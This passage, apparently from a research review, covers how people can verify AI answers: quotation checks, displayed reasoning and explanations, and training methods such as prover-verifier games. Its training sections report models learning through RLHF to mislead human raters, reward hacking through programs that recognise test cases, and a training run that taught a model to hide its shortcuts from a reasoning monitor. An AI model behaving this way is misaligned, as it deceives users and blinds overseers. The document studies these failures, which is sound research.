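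Quotations can also mislead by leaving something out. A chatbot could quote the HSE's maximum dose of paracetamol word for word but omit the warning about people who weigh less than 50 kg. The quotation would still pass any test of exact wording. To find the warning, the reader would have to open the page and read around the quoted sentence, losing much of the time that the quotation saved.

Contrary evidence on other pages is harder still to find. Menick and colleagues describe an answer that quotes a study without mentioning that several later studies failed to reproduce its result. They suggest having a second model look for quotations against the claim. This could help a reader who does not know what to search for, but the second model could also miss the later studies.

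Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. For example, to show that no American president was an AI researcher, a system would have to list the occupations of all the presidents. Requiring a quotation for every claim would therefore exclude some correct answers, or encourage the system to attach a quotation that only seems relevant.

An exact quotation also does not protect against a bad source. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. When asked what the lines on a person's palm mean, it replied "It means you are a heartless pig" and accurately quoted a humorous article as support. Restricting a system to approved sources would exclude that article, but Menick and colleagues point out that even good sources contain errors and that no list could cover every subject. Tables can be wrong too, so if the county had miscounted Ashby's burglaries, the checking program would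 still mark the wrong figure as verified.

### Marks from a faulty or dishonest program

The checking program can also make mistakes. Solatorio's rounding rule, as the paper defines it, rounds both the typed figure and the stored one before comparing them. If the designer allows rounding to whole numbers, a model can reasonably write 6% for growth of 5.7%. But the program will also mark 6.4% as verified, because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. Rounding only the stored figure would fix this. A reader who sees the mark can't tell which rule the program used.

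If the model types a tick or the word "verified" beside an invented figure, the figure's status doesn't change, because only the display program can set it. The reader could still mistake a typed tick for the real mark if the display shows both in the same place. Some participants in the 2006 phishing study made a similar mistake when they trusted a padlock inside a web page more than the browser's own. The display could remove typed ticks, or show the real marks in a margin that the model can't write in.

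Nothing in the design stops a dishonest company from writing a display program that marks every figure as verified. Solatorio suggests that data publishers could sign their figures digitally, as cameras sign photographs, but the company's program could skip the signature check and still show the mark. The reader would be relying on a check that the company controls, like a medicine buyer who texts a phone number that a forger printed on the pack.

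A reader can check a few figures without relying on the program by looking them up on the publisher's own page. If one marked figure in ten were false, someone who checked five at random would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one false figure, and someone who checked 20 would have about an 88% chance. Few people will check 20, but a journalist or a rival company might, and one false mark would be enough to show that the program can't be trusted.

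## Explanations and reasoning shown beside an AI answer

Tracing a figure to its table cell shows where the figure came from, but not whether the model drew the right conclusion from it. Many AI systems therefore add an explanation of why the answer is right, or display reasoning the model wrote before answering. This can backfire. In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an AI's explanation missed most of the wrong answers.

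### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They think it hardly matters whether the explanation also describes how the AI reached that answer.

One of their examples is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person who doubts this has to search the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. But a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through, because there may be another path.

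Suppose a program predicts that a hospital patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and highlights the patient's age, fast pulse and high temperature as the main factors. A doctor can confirm all three and still not know whether the prediction is right, because many patients with similar readings never develop sepsis. Highlighting can occasionally help a doctor spot a bad prediction. Fok and Weld mention a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung. But the diagnosis might still be correct, and the doctor would have to examine the scan from scratch to find out.

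Small changes to the question can also make an explanation useless. If an AI picks one of three exits as the nearest and draws the path to it, the user can't tell whether another exit is nearer without finding the paths to the other two.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of AI explanations, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tests where the explanation let the person check the AI's answer. It didn't happen in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three it also happened without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

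An answer that is easy to check can be useful even if the AI is usually wrong. In one example, Blake identifies 50% of images correctly and the AI only 10%, but Blake can always tell when the AI is right. Blake accepts the AI's correct answers and correctly identifies half of the other 90% of images, for a total of 55%.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five maze experiments with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them real. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

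The researchers varied the difficulty by using grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. For some participants they replaced the highlighted path with a written one ("left, up, right"), which was harder to follow. In another experiment they paid a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimated difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
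| No path or highlighted path | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No path or highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No path or highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path or highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent bonus or 50-cent bonus | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the first condition than in the second. The estimates are probably in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the largest mazes were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path as with it.

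In the smallest mazes the path made no clear difference, probably because finding the exit was about as easy as checking the path. The result for the middle size is harder to interpret because the interval includes both a large benefit and a small harm.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people weigh effort against benefits. A person can solve the maze, check the AI's path or accept it without checking. Checking becomes more attractive when it takes much less effort than solving, or when a mistake would have worse consequences. People face a similar choice when deciding whether to examine a banknote.

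The size of the bonus can greatly change how much checking is worth. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a perfect check raises the expected payment by 10 cents with the large bonus and by 0.2 cents with the small one. At the study's usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a participant earns 10 cents in 30 seconds and 0.2 cents in about half a second.

People also gave up money for explanations that were easy to use. In the last experiment, participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer for a maze that also had an explanation. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one.

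When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. The result has limited practical use, because software that can detect where a path crosses a wall could reject the suggestion without the user's help. The ordinary highlighted path was also unusually informative, since it contained a visible fault every time the AI was wrong, whereas a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may contain none.

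### Fact-checking with one-sided and two-sided explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested prose explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to judge. Participants saw the claims either alone or with one of four kinds of help. The help included explanations from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and Wikipedia paragraphs used in place of search results.

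| Help | Correct judgements when the one-sided explanation was right | Correct judgements when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One-sided explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People with the one-sided explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim and judged 74% correctly, while those with the paragraphs took 2.53 minutes and judged 73% correctly. But when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it did worse than those who had no help. Overall, people with the explanation were also slightly less accurate than the model, which was right about 78% of the claims.

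Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but it also made people less likely to accept the model's answer when it was right. GPT-3.5 could argue convincingly for a false claim, such as that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument for the claim repeated that he was third, while the argument against it correctly put him fifth. A reader who didn't already know Torre's rank had little basis for choosing between them.

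GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the comparison changes with better models. If people kept responding at the rates in the table, they would judge more claims correctly with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with the one-sided explanation and 72% with the two-sided one. But with the one-sided explanation, they would still misjudge most of the claims that the model got wrong. Two-sided explanations therefore make most sense where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

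Better models could also make the remaining errors harder to spot, because their explanations would contain fewer contradictions for readers to notice. When people correctly rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false but included facts that supported it.

### The same comparison with a reasoning model

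In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave 125 people with a high-school education problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of the model's answers, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

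| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't clearly support this, because people who saw the full reasoning had about the same d′ and the same share of correct judgements (60.4%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. People were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with any of the displays than consumers were at sorting euro notes.

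The explanations that people liked were unreliable guides to whether an answer was correct. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases and the full reasoning in 56.5%. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People seem to have treated reasoning they could follow as a sign that the answer was right.

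### Whether people read the reasoning

There is little evidence on how often people read a model's reasoning when nobody asks them to. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine participants reported reviewing the reasoning "sometimes" or "often". The researchers had recruited them for their familiarity with reasoning models, so their habits are weak evidence about ordinary users.

Raw reasoning is also hard to read. Participants in the user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found DeepSeek R1's reasoning more demanding and frustrating than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or reasoning known to be correct. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show a shorter version, which may be easier to read but can leave out the step that contains the mistake.

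Displayed reasoning can influence people even if they don't read it closely. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire. In the second half of the experiment, participants could see a personality rating for each candidate that they knew the AI could not see. They made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with short reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning.

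The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points for those who saw the long version of it. Part of this difference may come from the first half of the experiment, in which the AI had the same information as the participants and its reasoning helped them slightly. The increase in agreement is still a concern, because these people knew exactly what the AI was missing.

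Chen and colleagues animated the reasoning to encourage participants to read it, but the text appeared at 20 words per second, several times faster than most people read. Participants may have seen the text without following the argument, which could explain why the long reasoning was no more persuasive than the short version.

### Finding planted errors

People miss many errors even when a researcher asks them to look for one. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one AI explanation of whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations, and they asked each worker whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error.

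| Planted error | Share of people who reported an error | d′ calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% (false alarms) | – |
| Missing fact or step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text itself, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there, as with a missing padlock in a browser. Omissions were also the most common type of error when Park and colleagues examined explanations from six AI models in which no errors had been planted. Some participants may have noticed a gap but thought the missing step too obvious to count as a mistake.

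Using another model as a checker doesn't fully solve the problem. An AI checker prompted to look for omissions caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the error-free explanations.

Confident wording, such as "definitely", made people less likely to report an error in an explanation. They reported one in 41% of confidently worded explanations and 50% of cautiously worded ones. These figures seem to include explanations without errors, so confident wording may have made people less willing to object in general, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

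### Step-by-step and interactive layouts

Reasoning may be easier to check if the reader doesn't have to pick the steps out of a long block of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 university students ten worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. The students had to judge whether each solution was correct and identify the faulty step if they thought there was one.

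| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout. The first column therefore can't show whether the new layouts improved students' judgement or just made them more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because suspicion alone doesn't help a student find the step with the error among four to seven steps. Students with the diagram were also the fastest, at 58 seconds per solution compared with 65 for ordinary text, but this difference could be due to chance.

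All three new layouts used colours to link numbers in the solution to the question. In the earlier experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, coloured links lowered the share of errors that students caught. Zhou and colleagues may have got a better result because their layouts also separated the steps and their students had to point to the faulty one. The colours may do less harm when people have a reason to examine each step.

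*ReTrace* (2025) describes two other visual layouts for long reasoning. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, 16 with one layout and 17 with the other. The questions were too easy to show whether the layouts helped. Designers can also train models to write reasoning that people find easier to judge.

### Valid reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is valid on its face if a reader can see that each step follows from the facts given and that the steps lead to the answer. It is faithful if it records how the model actually produced the answer. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

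One arithmetic problem in the study by Zhou and colleagues is to find the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose a model reproduced the answer from its training data and wrote this calculation only afterwards. The calculation would be unfaithful, but it would still prove that the answer is 50. A faithful report that the number came from the training data would give the reader much less reason to believe the answer.

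*State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that the reasoning a model displays is often unfaithful. It can omit factors that affected the answer, and researchers have trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly. This is a serious problem for developers who want to learn why a model makes mistakes or predict how it will behave on other questions. But someone who only wants to know the area of a bathroom can check the displayed calculation without knowing how the model produced it.

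Fok and Weld make the same distinction. They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what an AI does well, but consider verifiability more important for a single decision. A program could faithfully show thousands of numerical weights that determined its prediction, and the reader would still have no practical way to check that prediction.

Valid reasoning guarantees a correct answer only if the starting facts are true and nothing important is missing. A chatbot could explain its paracetamol answer by stating that the daily maximum is 4,000 mg and that each tablet contains 500 mg, which makes eight tablets. The reader can check the division in seconds but has to look up the maximum. The calculation also leaves out the exceptions, the kind of gap that most of Park's participants missed. A short list of exceptions would help this reader more than a full record of how the model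 arrived at eight.

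## Training models so that people can catch their errors

Developers train a language model by rewarding some of its answers more than others, and the choice of reward affects which errors remain. If people reward answers that look right, training can remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss. Rewarding answers only for being correct avoids that problem but doesn't encourage clear writing. Several research groups have therefore looked for rewards that leave fewer errors that people can't catch.

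### Training for approval

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. Their models were tiny by today's standards, so the percentages they reported are mainly of historical interest.

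In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students who knew the programming language Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

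For the passages, the researchers tried two rewards. One was designed to match people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other to match the preferences of visitors to a chatbot comparison website. For the programs, the reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because the students' own tests were mostly simple.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
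|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models gave hardly any more correct answers after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

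People did not put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for the passages, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds.

After RLHF, the model's errors were harder for people to catch. Its arguments for wrong answers had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Now they were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selected quotations were more convincing. Its incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. One program passed every test the student tried but only 27% of the dataset's own tests, compared with 58% for the program the model wrote before RLHF.

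Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Training for correct answers alone

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

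Paid judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. As the model's training went on, the judges became slower and less accurate. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

This is compatible with the more encouraging result from Wen and colleagues, because the two groups made different comparisons. Training for correctness can make errors harder to spot than before training and still mislead people less than training for approval does.

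### How prover-verifier training works

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the solutions legible by adding a much smaller model, called the verifier, as a stand-in for a person of limited ability. They instructed the larger model, called the prover, either to solve the problem correctly (the helpful role) or to write a wrong solution that looks right (the deceptive role).

The method needs a large set of problems with known answers. The researchers used half of the problems to train the verifier and half to train the prover, in repeated rounds:

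1. The prover writes solutions, and the researchers select equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The verifier learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover then trains against this verifier. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions with high scores. In the deceptive role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions with high scores.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, return both models to their starting state, and begin the next round.

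Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier's scores for them average zero. The most successful version of the reward would work like this:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the deceptive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets the same reward for the third solution as for a wrong one, because the third solution is no more convincing than average. This pushes the prover towards solutions that a weak checker can follow, though it may get fewer problems right as a result. The researchers also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

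The deceptive role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. If the prover finds a trick that earns a high score for a wrong solution, the next round's training data includes examples of it, so the verifier can learn to reject it. The training aims for approximate soundness and completeness, and completeness here also requires the prover to get most problems right. Neither is guaranteed, since the researchers could test only a few kinds of attack.

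### Results for the verifier and for human judges

In later rounds, the prover generally needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. This happened when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable when the fraction was a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

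Human judges also assessed the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgements. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's solutions, which resembled human-written mathematics, and far more of them were correct.

The deceptive solutions became harder for people to catch, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result is correct, the same training produces clear solutions in one role and more persuasive errors in the other, and only an instruction determines which role the model plays. A user who sees a clear solution would have to trust that the company gave the right instruction.

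The judges' overall accuracy on helpful solutions is also an incomplete measure, because it combines catching errors with accepting correct solutions. It can rise even if the judges don't catch a larger share of the errors.

### The cost in accuracy

The legible model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other.

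A loss of accuracy this large is hard to justify by better checking alone. In 100 problems, the more accurate model would get 80 right and 20 wrong, while the legible one would get 60 right and 40 wrong. If people missed half of the more accurate model's errors, they would accept ten wrong answers. To accept no more than ten from the legible model, they could miss at most a quarter of its errors, and they would still have 20 fewer right answers to use.

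Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They train a solver only to produce correct answers. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and is penalized if it changes the answer. As in the earlier method, the translator also has a deceptive role, arguing for a wrong answer.

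| Model | School problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because Kim and Lee's version of the older method made the model write its proof without working through the problem first. They say this may have lowered the model's accuracy.

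It is also unclear whether the translations are easier for people to check. Kim and Lee found them shorter and more structured, but did not test them with human judges. The translator also has to keep the solver's answer, so when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, the translator writes a tidy argument for a wrong answer.

The reward is supposed to discourage convincing arguments for those wrong answers, but the published settings don't clearly do so. The translator loses 2 points for an argument that the verifier rates as less convincing than average, but with four attempts per problem, it loses at most about 1.7 points for the most convincing one. The translator therefore does best when its arguments for wrong answers are slightly more convincing than average.

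### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Another reason to train only the version that people read is that training a model's original reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions, according to Kirchner and colleagues. An accident at Google showed a related effect.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

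| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words in the reasoning associated with shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. The model would have mentioned 89 shortcuts in its reasoning and left out 11 at the start, then mentioned 80 and left out 46 by the end. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, even though the total rose from 100 to 126.

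In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues with a similar result. Training against a monitor that read the reasoning improved AI agents' performance but also taught them to hide their shortcuts from the monitor.

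Users can check an answer using valid reasoning, even if the model didn't reach the answer that way. But to detect shortcuts, developers need faithful reasoning, which shows how the model actually reached its answer. Keeping the model's original reasoning separate from the solution translated for users could serve both groups, as long as the developer doesn't train the original reasoning to look good.

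### Obvious and elusive errors in image descriptions

Pang and colleagues instead reward only the answer, but penalize an error more if people find it hard to see. So they first had to measure how hard different errors are to see.

The dataset has 2,728 items based on images. For a given item, a model might have to judge a claim about an image, choose or write an answer to a question, or correct a false description. For each text, five of 65 volunteers independently judged whether it matched the image, with a limit of 20 seconds.

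| Category | Items | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious error | 1,114 | At least four of the five caught it |
| Elusive error | 715 | At most two caught it, or three did with a median time above 12 seconds |
| No error | 899 | – |

Calling a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless" in a caption is an obvious error, but wrongly calling a boat "wooden" is an elusive one because the boat's material is hard to tell from the picture.

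Five judgements give only a rough measure of difficulty. If 60% of people would catch an error, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least four of five judges catch it, and about the same chance that no more than two do. The same error could therefore end up in either category by luck.

### How the penalty works

During training, a right answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer earns

−(λ/p)(1 − a)

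Here a is the share of people who judged the item correctly, p is the share of training items with human judgements, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by p makes up for the items without human judgements, which have no penalty.

Suppose λ is 1 and two-thirds of the items have human judgements, so λ/p is 1.5. If the model repeats the false claim about the wooden boat, which only one of five people caught, the weight 1 − a is 0.8 and the reward is −1.2. If it repeats a claim about a cloudless sky that all five rejected, the weight and the reward are both 0. Ordinary training for correct answers would give a reward of 0 in both cases.

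The strength of the penalty, λ, changes during training. It rises when the model's average error, weighted by 1 − a, is above a fixed limit and falls when that error is below the limit.

The weight comes from the false claim in the item, not from what the model wrote. So if the model rejects "wooden" and says the boat is made of glass, it gets the penalty for an elusive error, even though anyone could see the mistake.

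### Gains on elusive errors

Pang and colleagues tested the penalty on three openly available models that can read images, and compared it with training for correct answers alone.

| Model size (parameters) | Elusive items right before training | Trained for correct answers alone | Trained with the penalty | Gain from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 27.9% | 44.5% | 54.2% | 9.72 points |
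| 7 billion | 37.9% | 58.9% | 64.7% | 5.78 points |
| 8 billion | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% | 8.31 points |

On items with obvious errors, the penalty added at most 1.4 points. Overall accuracy rose slightly for all three models, whereas prover-verifier training gave up some accuracy. A simpler version with a fixed penalty did slightly better overall on two of the models but worse on elusive errors.

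The researchers then had three versions of the largest model describe the same images, and they picked out false sentences from the descriptions. Ten people judged 100 of these sentences per version without knowing which version had written them.

| Version | False sentences caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| Trained for correct answers alone | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
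| Trained with the penalty | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

The researchers scored only false sentences, so these hit rates don't show how often participants mistook true sentences for false ones. But participants didn't know which version wrote each sentence, so general suspicion is unlikely to explain the differences between versions.

### Removing errors or making them easier to see

People can catch a larger share of a model's errors even if no individual error has become easier to see, because training may have removed the hardest ones. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Apply the largest model's error rates to all 1,829 items with errors, and assume that people catch 90% of the obvious errors and 40% of the elusive ones:

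| Version | Obvious errors | Elusive errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 519 | 481 | 66% | 340 |
| Trained for correct answers alone | 216 | 309 | 61% | 207 |
| Trained with the penalty | 201 | 249 | 62% | 170 |

Training only for correct answers removed more easy-to-spot errors than hard-to-spot ones, so people would catch a smaller share of the errors that remained. But they would also miss far fewer errors in total, so a smaller share caught is not by itself a good reason to reject a more accurate model.

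The calculation reproduces about half of the fall from 70% to 60% in the human test, but almost none of the rise to 77.2%. The sentences may have become easier to check in some way that the calculation leaves out. Free descriptions may also contain a different mix of errors than the dataset does, and the sample was small, with ten judges and 100 sentences per version.

The penalty mainly removes errors that are hard to see. The reward doesn't encourage a model to point to the relevant part of the picture or explain its answer. Someone who asks what the boat is made of is more likely to get the right answer, but will find it just as hard to check. That person probably benefits more from fewer errors than from errors that are easier to catch. A user who has to check every answer anyway, such as a doctor reading a report on a scan, would still need help checking them.

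### Whether the results carry over to open questions

Wen and colleagues did not test open-ended questions, but they expect training for approval to have the same effect there. This seems likely, because the effect depends on raters missing errors, and raters probably miss more when they don't have the evidence in front of them. The people who judged answers about a passage could look at the passage, but someone rating an answer about a medicine or a tenancy dispute often has nothing to compare it with.

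Prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less useful where these are hard to obtain. Whether someone should accept a job offer, for example, has no known answer. They hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write legibly about other subjects, but they did not test this and trained on only one set of school problems.

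Training may not make answers easier for people to check, even when the correct answer is known. In the paracetamol calculation, a deceptive prover could replace the daily maximum of 4,000 mg with 5,000 mg and correctly work out that this makes ten tablets. A verifier can reject this solution only if it has the real maximum, and training against such a verifier may not help people who don't know that figure. In school arithmetic, the problems gave the verifier and the human judges everything they needed, which may be why training against the verifier helped the judges.

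The penalty for elusive errors has a similar limitation. If five volunteers had 20 seconds to judge a claim about drug doses, most would be guessing, so the weights would largely reflect luck. Raters with a web browser and five minutes per claim would produce better weights, but for 2,728 items with five judgements each, the maximum rating time would rise from 76 hours to 1,137.

Pang and colleagues also tested their models on other sets of images. On one test of false claims about images, models trained with the penalty were 0.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than those trained only for correct answers. On another, which counts invented objects in descriptions, two models improved and one got slightly worse. These gains are much smaller than those on the elusive items, though these tests also include errors that are easy to see.

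A more direct test would train models on mathematics and images, then ask them medical and legal questions whose answers experts already agree on. Ordinary people with web access could judge right and wrong answers under a time limit. Besides hit and false-alarm rates, the researchers should report how many wrong answers people accept per 100 questions, because a legible model that makes twice as many errors could have a better hit rate and its users could still accept more wrong answers.

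## Answers that come with a small test or a machine-checked proof

Prover-verifier training is meant to make a model's reasoning easier to follow, but the reader still has to judge that reasoning. For some questions, a model can instead supply a certificate, which is extra output that makes the answer quick to check. For example, a chatbot asked whether 8,633 is prime can reply that it isn't, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. The reader can confirm this by multiplying 89 by 97 on a phone. Without the factors, they would have to divide 8,633 by one prime after another until they reached 89, the 24th prime.

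The reader doesn't need to trust the chatbot or know how it found the factors. If the factors multiply to 8,633, the answer is correct, and no chatbot can produce a pair of factors that passes this test for a prime number.

A failed check proves much less than a successful one. If the chatbot had offered 87 × 99, the reader would get 8,613 and still not know whether 8,633 is prime. A claim that a number is prime is also harder to check. No single multiplication can show that 8,641 is prime, so the reader has to rule out 24 possible factors or use a test that requires more mathematics.

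### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A quick random test can check the results of some long calculations. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each number in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a random test that checks such a product faster than redoing the whole multiplication.

Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a chatbot gives the last number as 51. To test the chatbot's product, the user tosses a coin for each column to decide whether to include it, and then does three things:

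1. Add up the chosen columns of B.
2. Multiply A by the result.
3. Add up the same columns of the chatbot's product and compare the two totals.

| Columns chosen | A times the sum from B | Sum from the chatbot's product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
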